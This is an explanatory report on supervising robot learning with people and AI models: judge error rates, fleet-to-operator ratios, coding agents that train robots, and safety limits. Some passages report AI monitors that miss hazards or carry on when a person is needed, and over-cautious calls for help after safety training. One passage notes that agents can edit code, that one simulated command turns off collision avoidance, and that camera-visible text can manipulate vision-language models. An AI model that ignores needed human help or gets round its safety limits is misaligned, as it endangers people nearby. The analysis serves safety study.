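Camera angle is another source of variation. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2026), in *More Views, More Problems?*, used a camera on a robot's wrist to photograph objects from directly above and from many points around them, then had several vision-language models describe the photographs. One model described metal tweezers as "metal tongs" from above but named them correctly from a better angle. With Qwen 2.5 VL, the best angle gave a better description than the view from above for up to 70% of the real tools. The researchers found the best angle by comparing the models' descriptions with correct ones, which a working robot wouldn't have.

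GPT-4.1 also combined the descriptions from all the angles. This sometimes added useful detail, turning "red and yellow pliers" into "insulated combination pliers". But with 3D-printed copies of the tools, which lack the usual colours and textures, it sometimes combined several poor descriptions into one specific mistake, such as calling a wing nut a "black three-blade boat propeller".

Newer models would probably recognise more of the objects, and describing a tool is a different task from correcting a robot. But a supervisor with one fixed camera could easily have a similar problem. If the angle makes a half-inserted plug look fully inserted, it will look that way on every attempt.

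### Random errors and shared errors

Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five judges are each wrong about 20% of attempts, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If five supervisors each misjudge 20% of a robot's attempts and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. Voting doesn't reduce the error rate for five copies of a model that all misjudge the same attempts, so their majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

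Real judges are usually somewhere in between. The middle column below assumes that 10% of attempts fool every judge and that each judge independently misjudges 11% of the rest, so each is still wrong 20% of the time.

| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, some shared errors | Majority wrong, same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
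| 25 | Less than 0.1% | 10% | 20% |

In the middle column, going from five judges to 25 hardly helps, because the majority is still wrong about any attempt that all the judges get wrong. A different kind of check, such as measuring the force on the plug, could catch some of those attempts. Extra camera angles may help less than expected if the same model interprets them all, as the wing nut example shows.

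Averaging corrections reduces random error but not a constant bias. Suppose a person's corrections are centred on the socket, with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres. The average of 16 independent corrections will typically be off by about 1 millimetre, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. If a badly calibrated camera shifts every automated correction 4 millimetres to the left, the average will still be off by 4 millimetres after a thousand corrections.

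A reinforcement learner can recover from this error if it explores far enough to find the socket, because only the correct position earns a reward. But if the same camera also makes a misplaced plug look inserted, the judge may reward the robot for going to the wrong place. Using separate sensors for correcting and judging would reduce that risk.

People have consistent faults too. One operator may always lift the plug too high or take the same unnecessary detour. A second operator could expose such habits, whereas a second copy of the same AI model would probably repeat the first copy's faults. But operators with the same training or the same misleading display may make some of the same mistakes.

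Researchers could test an AI supervisor much as *GAINS* tested two human operators. They would show it the same recorded failures several times, then repeat the test with reworded instructions and a slightly different camera position. The share of answers that changed would show how consistent it was. They would also need to compare its answers with what the robot should have done, since a supervisor could be consistently wrong.

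### Helping people to teach better

People might correct robots more consistently if they had more warning. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that draws the robot's planned path in the real workspace. The display shows the next 1.5 seconds of movement and updates every half second, so the operator can take over before the robot makes a mistake. It continues to show the policy's planned path during the correction, and the operator can hand back control when that path looks right.

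Each correction produces pairs of movements that start from the same position. Each pair contains the movement the policy planned and the one the robot carried out instead. Training teaches the policy to prefer the second, much as it would with a preference label.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on four real tasks, using five correction episodes per condition. One type of policy reached an average success rate of 70.3%, compared with 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For a pretrained vision-language-action model, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. These comparisons test the preview together with a new training method, so they don't show how much the preview alone contributed.

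Policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on corrections that came after a mistake.

Both experiments used imitation learning. A reinforcement learner might benefit less from a preview that prevents every mistake, because its critic also learns from failures. Jiang and colleagues argue that the preview makes it less mentally tiring to predict what the robot will do, although the operator also has to keep checking the displayed path.

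Feedback after a demonstration may help novices as well. The software in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) checks each demonstration and points out problems such as inefficient movements or joints close to their limits. In a pilot study with three novices, the one who received this feedback improved faster than the other two, but that person may simply have been a faster learner.

Other systems share control between a person and an AI. The AI copilot in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) adjusts a person's movements during delicate tasks. In a user study, assistance raised the success rate and people reported a lower workload. The study alternated between assisted and direct control, which reduced the chance that practice explained the difference.

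In *NestDex* (2026), a person steers the robot's arm while a learned policy coordinates its fingers. One operator collected demonstrations for six tasks and succeeded more often than with ordinary remote control. A test with several operators could show whether the system makes their demonstrations more alike.

The display may also affect consistency. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) compared a realistic picture of the robot's hand with two simplified versions that used brightness to show contact. It measured, among other things, how much novices' demonstrations varied between attempts.

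Sky TG24's Italian news article *Robot, aiutati che l'AI ci aiuta* (2026) describes a related experiment at the University of California, Irvine, in which AI helped people become better at teaching robots complex tasks. Unlike in AGPS, the person remains the teacher.

AI assistance can also make different people's errors more alike. If a copilot always moves the gripper 2 millimetres too far to the right, every operator who trusts it will record the same error, and adding more operators would do little to correct it. Researchers who test copilots should therefore check whether the demonstrations are accurate as well as consistent.

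## How many robots can one supervisor serve?

An operator who corrects a robot under HIL-SERL has to watch it throughout training, because nothing warns them when it is about to make a mistake. They can't help a second robot without missing mistakes by the first. Yu and colleagues conclude that most systems of this kind are still limited to about one operator per robot.

One person can supervise several robots if a program such as FLOAT monitors each robot and alerts the person when an attempt goes wrong. A person or program then has to decide which robot gets help when several need it at once.

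### Deciding which robot gets help

Fleet-DAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, gives every robot a priority score at each time step and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free. A supervisor who takes over a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so the software can't move them between robots every few steps.

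The scoring rule that worked best, called C.U.R., gives first priority to robots that can't continue without a hard reset. It then prioritizes robots whose policy is uncertain, measured by how much several copies of the policy network disagree, and finally robots that a separate critic predicts will soon need a hard reset.

Early in training, C.U.R. leaves stuck robots idle. An untrained policy would soon get them stuck again, so supervisors steer the other robots instead, which produces examples for the shared policy to learn from. Fleet-DAgger uses imitation learning, so only the supervisors' movements train the policy.

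Hoque and colleagues measure the result as return on human effort:

ROHE = (M/N) · Σr / (1 + Σh)

N is the number of robots, M the number of supervisors, Σr the fleet's total reward and Σh the total time supervisors spend helping, in hundreds of steps. If two supervisors spend a combined 200 steps helping four robots, and the robots complete 60 tasks, the score is (2/4) · 60/(1 + 2), or 10. With only 100 steps of help for the same 60 tasks, the score would be 15. The score doesn't count time supervisors spend waiting for requests, although an employer would still have to pay for it.

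In simulation, 100 robots shared 10 supervisors, which were fully trained policies rather than people. The C.U.R. rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the other allocation rules, and its robots completed more tasks in all three environments. It also needed fewer hard resets, except in a task where a robotic hand turned a cube. The robots' policy was still poor at that task, and Hoque and colleagues suggest that resetting a robot quickly only gave it another chance to drop the cube.

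The advantage was much smaller when two people supervised four real arms pushing a cube across a board. Hoque and colleagues suggest that trouble was harder to predict from camera images. Uncertainty was also a less reliable sign that a robot needed help, because people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which can make a policy that copies them seem unsure even when either push would work.

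### A queue of requests

ARMADA, the system for which Yu and colleagues developed FLOAT, uses a simpler rule. When FLOAT detects a failure, the robot's computer adds a request to a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest request.

Sometimes the robot has already made the task impossible, for example by tipping over a cup of marbles. ARMADA then moves the arm back to the last point where the attempt's FLOAT score was at most a fifth of its current value, while a person puts the marbles back. The operator can demonstrate the right movement from there.

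Over three rounds of practice on four tasks, ARMADA raised the success rate by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain with Sirius, a method that requires constant watching. The human intervention rate fell by 23.3 points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA needed more intervention in the first round, partly because of the rewinding.

Yu and colleagues also ran a towel-folding policy on three robots at once, in 20-minute rounds. They collected more than twice as much human correction data as with one robot in the same time, and the policy improved more on a scene it hadn't practised in. They don't say how many operators served the three robots, so the test shows that parallel practice helps, but not how many robots one person can supervise.

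### An upper limit from the intervention rate

If a person controls each robot for a fraction h of its time steps, N robots need N · h of a person's time, so one person can serve at most 1/h robots.

| Training system | Human intervention rate | Most robots one person could serve |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (October tests) | 54.03% | 1.9 |
| HIL-SERL (June tests) | 34.3% | 2.9 |
| UniIntervene (October tests) | 18.84% | 5.3 |
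| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 7.0 |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 130 |

The June rate comes from Deng and colleagues, and the other rates come from *UniIntervene++*. The limit for HIL-SERL depends on which tasks the robots learned and how readily the operator stepped in.

The limit also varies widely between tasks, which the figure of 130 doesn't show. People controlled the robot for 2.58% of steps during tube insertion, which gives a limit of 39 robots. For whiteboard wiping the rate was 0.01%, which gives a limit of 10,000. For towel folding it was 0.00%, so the formula sets no limit.

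One person could not look after 10,000 robots. These rates all come from experiments with a single robot arm, and the formula counts only the time a person spends steering it.

### Why the real number is lower

Even if one supervisor has enough time in total, several robots can need help at the same moment. A standard queueing model can estimate the resulting delay. It assumes that requests arrive at random, corrections vary in length, each robot that needs help stops until it gets it, and the supervisor switches between robots instantly.

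| Robots per person, each needing help 0.77% of the time | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait, compared with an average correction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10% | 0.1 times as long |
| 65 | 50% | 0.9 times as long |
| 104 | 78% | 3 times as long |
| 130 | 94% | 9 times as long |

If an average correction took five seconds, a robot in the largest fleet would wait more than 40 seconds for help. That may be acceptable for an arm that can stop safely, but not for one holding something that is about to fall.

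Requests from real robots are also likely to come in clusters, because robots that share one policy are all unskilled at the same time. In the *UniIntervene++* experiments, people took over mainly during early exploration. If all of their interventions had fallen in the first tenth of training, the intervention rate during that period would have been 7.7%, and one person could have served at most 13 robots.

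**Switching takes time.** Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can move between robots without delay. Suppose instead that a supervisor needs eight seconds to find the right camera view, understand the problem and take the controls, then two seconds to make the correction. Each request then takes ten seconds instead of two, and the limit falls from 130 robots to 26.

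False alarms also take up an operator's time. On average, FLOAT wrongly raised a warning on 3.2% of the normal steps in a mug-hanging task and 0.7% in a marble-pouring task. If each false alarm occupied an operator only for as long as it lasted, 31 mug-hanging robots that never failed would still take up all of one operator's time.

Having to reset the scene between attempts limits how many robots one person can serve. In HIL-SERL's timing-belt task, a person did this at least 540 times in six hours, or about once every 40 seconds. If each reset took ten seconds, one person could serve at most four such robots, even if none of them needed a correction. A better policy wouldn't remove this limit, because successful attempts need resets too, and a faster policy needs them more often.

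Software can sometimes do the resetting, but Yu and colleagues say existing methods work only for simple, reversible actions such as picking an object up and putting it down. A robot can return a block to its starting place more easily than it can collect spilled marbles.

An operator may be responsible for preventing collisions. While the operator spends ten seconds correcting one robot, 25 others move unobserved, so limits on force and movement have to protect the robots.

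### What larger fleets have achieved

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve real robots, or six each. Giving the two people different jobs reduced switching.

The teleoperator sits at a console with a virtual-reality headset and only corrects robots. The job requires habits that often take weeks or months to learn, such as slowing down at the right moment and lifting the arm enough to clear the hole when inserting a test tube. The floor operator walks among the robots, resets scenes and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs help. Floor operators soon learn where the policy tends to fail and can set up those situations again to collect useful corrections.

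A small vision-language model is trained on the floor operator's decisions and can also send takeover requests. A second model, VLAC-CUT, divides the robots' own attempts into segments. HELP keeps the segments in which the robot made progress or recovered from a mistake, and discards those in which it stood idle or caused a failure. With the same amount of human correction, adding these segments made the gains in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. The final policies succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts on four tasks.

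HELP actually ran with six robots per person, so its ratio is a better guide to current practice than the theoretical limit of 130. But one of the two people mainly handled monitoring and resets, so the system reorganised that work without removing it.

*Learning while Deploying* (2026) used a larger fleet of 16 two-armed robots to train one policy with reinforcement learning, using both the robots' own attempts and human interventions. The policy averaged a 95% success rate across eight tasks, some of which took three to five minutes. *SOP* (2026) also combines data from several physical robots to train a large pretrained policy on multiple tasks.

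*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained a policy on 96 robots with no new human corrections after the initial training. When an attempt fails, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds from shortly before the end of the recording. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts, including those by other robots, for similar moments and trains the policy to copy the movements that worked there.

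On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Each rate comes from 120 attempts on two robots that had collected none of the training data, which is stronger evidence than most single-arm experiments provide.

People still had to judge every attempt and reset every scene. Each robot finished a phone-packaging attempt about every four minutes, so the 96 robots together finished one every 2.5 seconds on average. If judging and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, the fleet would need about 12 people for those two jobs, or one for every eight robots. So even without corrections, the number of robots per person would not be much higher than HELP's.

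Faults that are rare for a single robot also become frequent in a large fleet. The 96-robot run had a fault every 22 minutes on average, or one per robot every 35 hours. Faults accounted for only 1.3% of total robot time. The control software restarted failed programs while the other robots carried on, but it can't repair broken hardware.

### Training without a person at each robot

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, tried to automate resets and judging as well. Their system relies on coding agents, language models that write and run programs. The agents write the software that handles resets and judges attempts, then run experiments to find a better way of training the policy. Unlike AGPS, they don't steer the robots through difficult moments.

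People help with the first stage, which happens once per task. The agent writes three kinds of program, and a person assesses them:

- **Safety limits.** If the robot leaves a permitted range of positions or movements, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets.
- **Judging.** A person supplies a few minutes of successful and failed examples, and the agent writes a program to tell them apart. For pin insertion, the program checks the pin's alignment in the image, the height of the gripper and the force on it. For threading a cable tie, it uses two camera views to reduce false positives and answers in under 150 milliseconds.
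- **Resetting.** The agent combines ready-made tools for finding objects, planning movements and gripping. To reset a computer graphics card, for example, the robot finds the card in its slot, pulls it out and carries it back to the starting position. The program checks the force on the gripper to detect whether the card is slipping.

The reset can return the robot to a point partway through the task. For pin insertion, the robot picks up a pin and holds it above the hole, so the policy starts at the difficult part.

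The programs then stay fixed while the agent works on the policy without human help. It can write a control program or train a neural network by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. It reads research papers, changes the training code, tests the result on the robot and examines the recordings. For pin insertion, it was told to reach 100% success over 50 consecutive attempts.

Up to eight stations can work at once, each with two arms, its own computer and its own agent. The agents try different ideas and share code through Git, a system for tracking changes to software. In one pin-insertion run, they tried at least 76 ideas, and a few produced most of the improvement. Keeping the policy close to recorded examples during reinforcement learning helped most, raising the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points.

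### How much time eight robots saved

Xiao and colleagues timed two tasks with different numbers of robots. In Push-T, the robot slides a T-shaped block into a target position without gripping it. In pin insertion, it puts pins into holes 4 millimetres wide.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Robot-hours, one robot | Robot-hours, eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
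| Pin insertion | More than 90 minutes | About 40 minutes | More than 1.5 | 5.3 |

On Push-T, eight times as many robots made training about two and a half times as fast but used roughly three times as many robot-hours. This is likely because most ideas bring little or no improvement. Eight agents will find a good idea sooner than one, but until then most of the stations will be testing less useful ones.

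The best policies had a 99% success rate, but the robot could retry up to eight times within an attempt, so this figure isn't comparable with success rates for a single try. If each try were independent, a policy that worked 44% of the time would succeed at least once in eight tries 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues allow retries because a useful robot should be able to recover from a mistake.

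The ENPIRE paper also reports that its system reached 100% at pin insertion faster than a leading human-in-the-loop method, but the text does not state how much faster. The comparison method came from an earlier paper with the same first author, and ENPIRE's agents could build on that method's reinforcement learning software. The result therefore suggests that an agent can improve an existing method quickly, but does not show that it could develop an equally good one from scratch. The training time also appears to exclude the first stage, in which people helped build the resets and the judge.

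### Where the agents failed

Xiao and colleagues tested three coding agents on Push-T: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running Kimi K2.6. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on real hardware. In simulation, Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long.

In this test, the agents wrote control programs instead of training neural networks. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction and movement that vary between trials and between robots, which makes it harder to tell whether a change in the program helped. A program may work three times in a row by chance. For later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to combine programs with learned policies.

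According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, Codex performed best in most cases. The software around the model also affected performance. On an easier version of Push-T, Opus 4.7 did worse in Codex than in Claude Code.

Giving an agent more information didn't always help either. Codex was fastest when it could view images directly. It was slower when it had to call a separate program to describe them than when it had no image descriptions and relied on the robot's other data. Xiao and colleagues blame the time spent on repeated calls.

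### What people and AI supervisors cost

ENPIRE gives each robot its own agent, so one AI supervisor serves only one robot. The saving comes from running more copies of the agent without training more people.

Those copies become less efficient as the fleet grows. Xiao and colleagues measured how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, the agents used. Tokens used per minute rose roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then much faster at eight. The total number of tokens needed to produce a successful policy also grew much faster than training time fell.

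The robots in the larger fleet also spent more of their time idle, so the 16 robot-hours for Push-T include a larger share of waiting than the five robot-hours with one robot. A single robot has to wait while its agent reads results or writes code. In a larger fleet, robots also wait while agents summarise what the others have done.

People still worked in the laboratory. The paper thanks five people for "fleet operation" but doesn't describe what they did. Even if a person doesn't need to watch each robot, someone still has to maintain the fleet.

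Xiao and colleagues report tokens and not prices, so a comparison with operators' wages has to use assumed figures. If a person earns w an hour and serves N robots, human supervision costs w/N per robot-hour. If an AI supervisor costs c per robot-hour to run and F to set up, and the setup lasts for H robot-hours, the AI is cheaper when

c + F/H < w/N

Suppose an operator earns $30 an hour. Supervision then costs $30 per robot-hour if the operator supervises one robot and $5 if they supervise six, as in HELP. If an AI supervisor costs $3,000 to set up and engineers use it for only 16 robot-hours, setup alone costs about $188 per robot-hour. Over 1,000 robot-hours, setup costs $3 per robot-hour. The AI would then be cheaper than HELP's operators if it cost less than $2 per robot-hour to run, and cheaper than one operator per robot if it cost less than $27.

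Reusing the setup therefore matters a great deal. In ENPIRE, a written summary of the pin-insertion experiments helped the agents reach a high success rate at inserting graphics cards, but the new task still needed its own reset and judging programs.

The comparison also depends on whose work the AI replaces. ENPIRE's agents choose and adjust the training method, which is normally an engineer's job, so w should include some of an engineer's time as well as the operator's. AutoSERL does much less but needs almost no computing power, because its rules use only simple geometry. AGPS is in between. Its vision-language model needs a server with eight graphics processors, but calls become rare as the policy improves, so several robots could probably share one server. They would then have the same problem as robots that share a human operator, which is that most requests arrive early in training.

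## What can go wrong when AI guides a physical robot?

An AI supervisor gives the most guidance early in training, when the policy is least able to recover from bad guidance. A wrong instruction at that stage can bend a connector, knock a camera out of position or injure someone who has reached in to reset the scene.

### How a wrong instruction reaches the robot

In AGPS, a mistake can travel all the way from a camera image to the motors. When Chen and colleagues had the vision-language model hang the decorative cord without any learning, it sometimes missed the thin string and marked the surface of the table instead. Suppose the table is 10 centimetres below the string. The mistake would then pass through these steps:

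1. The depth camera correctly measures the distance to the marked point. That point is on the table, so the software places the string 10 centimetres too low.
2. To work out the movement, the software subtracts the string's position from the hook's. The result is 10 centimetres too high.
3. The arm follows the plan and stops with the string 10 centimetres above the hook.
4. The success classifier finds nothing on the hook, so the reward is zero.
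5. The software stores every step in the replay buffer, and the learner trains on them.

This attempt wastes a few seconds and touches nothing. A mistake about the hook could be worse. If the model estimated the hook's position 10 centimetres too low, the arm would lower the string too far and might push the gripper into the hook's stand.

Like SERL, AGPS moves the arm with a spring-like controller. If the stiffness were 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 10 centimetres inside a solid object would make the arm press on the object with a steady force of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram mass. A cap like SERL's, limiting the gap between the arm and its target to 1 centimetre in the controller's calculation, would keep the force from rising above 10 newtons.

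Software could catch the mistake before the arm moves. The gripper is already holding the string, so a program could compare the marked position with that of the fingers. A motion planner could reject a target inside a known object. Once contact begins, a force threshold could stop the arm within milliseconds. After the attempt, a person or a program could still remove the bad steps from the buffer.

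AGPS prompts the model for a safe sequence of movements and gives it the outer bounds of the workspace, but the paper describes no force threshold. The model plans from one image with depth information and gets no force readings, although the policy does. FLOAT can't block a bad waypoint, and if the attempt still looks abnormal afterwards, it calls the same model again.

Chen and colleagues argue that failed guidance is useful because the policy learns from the low reward to avoid it. That is reasonable if the arm touches nothing and the mistake is rare. If the model keeps repeating the mistake, training slows down because the robot spends its time on movements that never reach the goal.

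More training won't fix a mistake that changes the equipment. If a bad waypoint makes the robot bend a contact inside a socket, even a correct insertion fails, and the critic starts to lower its value estimate for the correct movement. If the robot knocks a fixed camera, every later keypoint can shift in the same direction. Someone has to notice these faults before they can be repaired.

AI feedback can also reward a robot for completing a task unsafely. A classifier that checks only whether the plug is in gives full reward even if the robot scraped the motherboard while inserting it. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) measured safety separately from success in 66 simulated scenarios with five types of robot, and even the strongest policy completed some tasks unsafely. Changing the layout or appearance of the scene reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of the command did. The paper concludes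 that safety depends on how well a policy perceives and controls its movements, so adding a filter afterwards isn't enough.

### Why a pause helps with a plug but not with a falling cup

The AGPS policy acts every tenth of a second, but it has to pause while the large model answers. Chen and colleagues give no response time, but *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports average delays of 3.10 and 6.25 seconds for two AI systems that watch household robots for danger. The table uses the shorter delay.

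| Situation | Movement in one control step (0.1 s) | Movement during a 3.1-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Plug resting on a table | None | None |
| Part on a conveyor belt moving at 20 cm per second | 2 cm | 62 cm |
| Cup falling from a table 75 cm high | 5 cm | Hits the floor after 0.39 s |
| Person walking at 1.6 metres per second | 16 cm | 5 metres |

For the plug, the pause only delays the robot by 31 control steps, because the image the model analysed is still accurate when the answer arrives. The cup hits the floor before the robot could have taken a fourth step. The conveyor falls between these two cases, because a program could compensate for the delay by aiming 62 centimetres ahead of the part, but a 10% error in its speed estimate would make the gripper miss by about 6 centimetres.

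Letting the robot keep moving during the query would be worse. At 10 centimetres per second, the arm would travel 31 centimetres before the answer arrived, about twice the distance from start to socket in AutoSERL's insertion tasks.

Pausing can be unsafe even when nothing in the scene is moving. A spring-like controller keeps pressing on a jammed plug as long as its target position lies beyond the obstacle, so the software has to move the target back to the arm's actual position before pausing.

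Pu and colleagues tried to reduce the delay by combining a small model with a large one. The small model labels each camera frame green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot at once. Yellow sends the case to the large model while the small one keeps monitoring. The combination scored 24.94 out of 100 for safety, compared with 18.04 for the small model alone, and took almost the same time (3.10 seconds against 3.07). It was twice as fast as the system that took 6.25 seconds, but still much too slow to catch a falling cup. A force threshold in the arm's controller could react in time to a collision because it doesn't have to interpret an image.

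### Limits on position and force

A workspace limit is the simplest safeguard. The controller rejects any target outside a fixed range, so a badly wrong waypoint can't move the gripper outside that range.

It gives much less protection near the target. In AutoSERL's insertion tasks, Liu and colleagues started the gripper about 15 centimetres from the socket and let it descend up to 16 centimetres. The robot needs some of that extra centimetre to seat the plug, but it can also use it to press a misaligned plug against the rim. At the stiffness in the earlier example, pressing one centimetre produces 10 newtons of force.

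AGPS's action mask has the same weakness. It restricts where the gripper may go, but not how hard it pushes. In the pseudocode, the mask applies only after FLOAT has detected a problem. Keeping the gripper inside a box also does little to constrain the elbow, which can still hit a shelf.

ENPIRE automatically resets the robot after it breaks a safety limit, which gives the learner a clear example of what to avoid. This reset would be dangerous if a person's hand were in the workspace, because it moves the arm again. A robot that detects a person should stay still until someone restarts it.

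Because ENPIRE's eight stations run unattended, Xiao and colleagues also limit the torque of each gripper. The fingers close with a set force and don't drive to a fixed width. The limit also reduces how hard the robot can push with the object it holds, because the object slips once the push exceeds the friction:

P = 2 · μ · F

Here P is the largest push the grip can resist before the pin slides, F is the force from each of the two fingers and μ is the coefficient of friction. If each finger presses with 20 newtons and μ is 0.4, the pin starts to slide when the push reaches 16 newtons.

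The gripper's force limit supports the ENPIRE paper's claim that a bad contact ends in a safe stall rather than a damaging push. However, each arm's six joints follow position targets, so the gripper's limit doesn't control how hard a wrist or elbow hits something. Xiao and colleagues don't report contact forces or the number of damaged parts.

On a real robot, force and position limits belong in a controller that the AI agent can't edit. ENPIRE's limits stay fixed after set-up, but its coding agents can run commands without a person approving each one, and they have unrestricted internet access. In the simulated version, the agents also have a command that turns off collision avoidance, intended for short movements that need contact. Text or objects in a camera's view can also manipulate a vision-language model, which is another reason to keep the limits outside the model.

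### Predicting danger a few steps ahead

Fixed limits act at the moment of contact or at the edge of the workspace. A safety critic tries to act earlier. It works like the ordinary critic, but it estimates the risk of a violation instead of future reward. After each step, training moves its estimate towards

c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · Q_risk(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the step broke a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and Q_risk(s′, a′) is the estimated risk of the next step. As in FARL, a recovery policy takes control if the estimate exceeds a limit.

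The discount factor γ_risk determines how early recovery starts. Suppose the policy is certain to hit a wall, γ_risk is 0.8 and the risk limit is 0.3. Five steps before the collision, the risk is 0.8^5, or 0.33, so recovery starts half a second ahead. If only half of such attempts end in a collision, recovery starts two steps ahead. With a γ_risk of 0.98, a certain collision would trigger recovery 59 steps ahead, or almost six seconds. That is half of a full attempt at HIL-SERL's USB task, so the robot might hardly get to practise near the socket.

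A safety critic can learn to recognise violations only from examples. *Recovery RL*, which Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021, therefore trains its critic on recorded violations before the robot starts practising. In their physical experiments, it achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. FARL's 73.1% reduction in failures is one of the few other measurements of a safeguard's effect on a real robot arm.

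AutoSERL's rules don't need examples of violations. Liu and colleagues recorded a demonstration that stayed clear of obstacles, so steering the arm back to that path also steers it away from them. But if an obstacle moves onto the path, or someone leaves a screwdriver there, replaying the recording will drive the arm into it. The recovery rule acts only after 20 steps without enough progress. At ten steps a second, a jammed plug could press on the socket for two seconds before the arm retreats, so the robot still needs a limit on how hard it can push.

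### What the operator would have noticed

The human operator in HIL-SERL is there to correct the policy, but can also notice smoke, a cable caught on the robot's elbow or a colleague leaning over the table. An automated supervisor can respond only to what its sensors record. For USB insertion, AGPS uses two cameras, both on the robot's wrist, which show the plug well but don't give a steady view of the room.

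The systems differ in how much human protection they kept.

| System | Protection during training | People who may still be nearby |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | An operator watches and can take over; force limit | The operator |
| AGPS | Movement box; no human stop described | Whoever resets the scene |
| AutoSERL | Path and recovery rules; no human stop described | Whoever labels each attempt |
| UniIntervene++ | A person can override every controller | The person with the override |
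| ENPIRE | Movement limits and torque-limited grippers; runs unattended | Fleet staff |

Commercial robot arms normally come with an emergency stop, so the AGPS and AutoSERL laboratories probably had one within reach, but it protects the robot only if somebody is watching.

In *UniIntervene++*, a scheduler chooses between the policy and the automated helpers. The human override is separate from the scheduler, which can't block it. When a person takes over with a SpaceMouse, whichever controller is running stops.

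When AI replaces a robot's operator, the people who still work around the robot can be at more risk than the operator was. An operator usually sits at a distance with a hand on the controls. Someone who resets a towel or a cable has to reach into the space where the arm moves, perhaps while a program controls when the next attempt starts.

### How well people watch a machine that rarely fails

An override works only if the person notices the problem in time, and good automation makes problems harder to notice. The longest *UniIntervene++* run, on ring transfer, took 82,000 steps over 131 minutes. People controlled 0.30% of those steps, or about 24 seconds of movement, and the person with the override only had to watch the rest.

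In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this kind of monitoring. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to report a fault. Volunteers caught far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They caught most of the failures when watching the gauges was their only task.

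This result is a warning for laboratories that give one person several robots. Someone resetting one robot while a second trains is in much the same position as the volunteers with three tasks. Giving them less to do wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people's attention also declined in Mackworth's clock test, where they only had to watch.

In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety operator was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

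Neither case involved training a robot arm, so we can't use them to estimate how often a robot's supervisor would miss a danger. They do suggest that a person should back up automatic force and movement limits rather than be the only protection against a collision.

### Can a vision-language model recognise a hazard?

If people are poor at monitoring robots, a model might also take over that job. Pu and colleagues tested this with 438 simulated and AI-generated videos in which a household robot causes an accident. They marked when the robot visibly began to move towards danger and when the accident became unavoidable. The best time for a warning was between those two moments, with at least 0.2 seconds left to react.

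| Model | Raised an alarm | Alarm before the danger began | Alarm at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| Combined small and large model | 86.5% | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% |

The high figures in the second column are misleading. Every video contained an accident, so a model that raised an alarm at the start of each one would score 100%. Many alarms came before any sign of an accident was visible. The combined system raised fewer of these premature alarms, but in about 19% of all the videos its alarm came only after the impact.

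The general models also had the advantage of identifying the moment of danger in a recording, where the time they took to answer didn't count. On a working robot, a three-second delay could make the warning arrive after the accident, even if the model identified the right moment.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better on a related test. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,092 tasks based on single images and 540 based on short image sequences. Each model had to decide what the robot should do next, such as carry on, add a precaution, recover from a failure by itself or call a person. To get full credit, the model also had to identify the danger and propose a workable action. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%.

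The choice between recovering and calling a person matters most for unattended training.

| Model | Called a person when the robot could recover | Tried to recover when a person was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 1.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 7.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B after safety training | 55.6% | 0.0% |

Claude's errors were mostly on the side of caution. But it failed to call for help in about one in eleven of the cases that needed a person, including 3.8% in which it carried on as if nothing were wrong. Safety training removed the small Qwen model's dangerous errors, but the model then called a person for more than half of the failures that the robot could have handled. In a fleet, those extra calls would use up much of the time that automation was meant to save.

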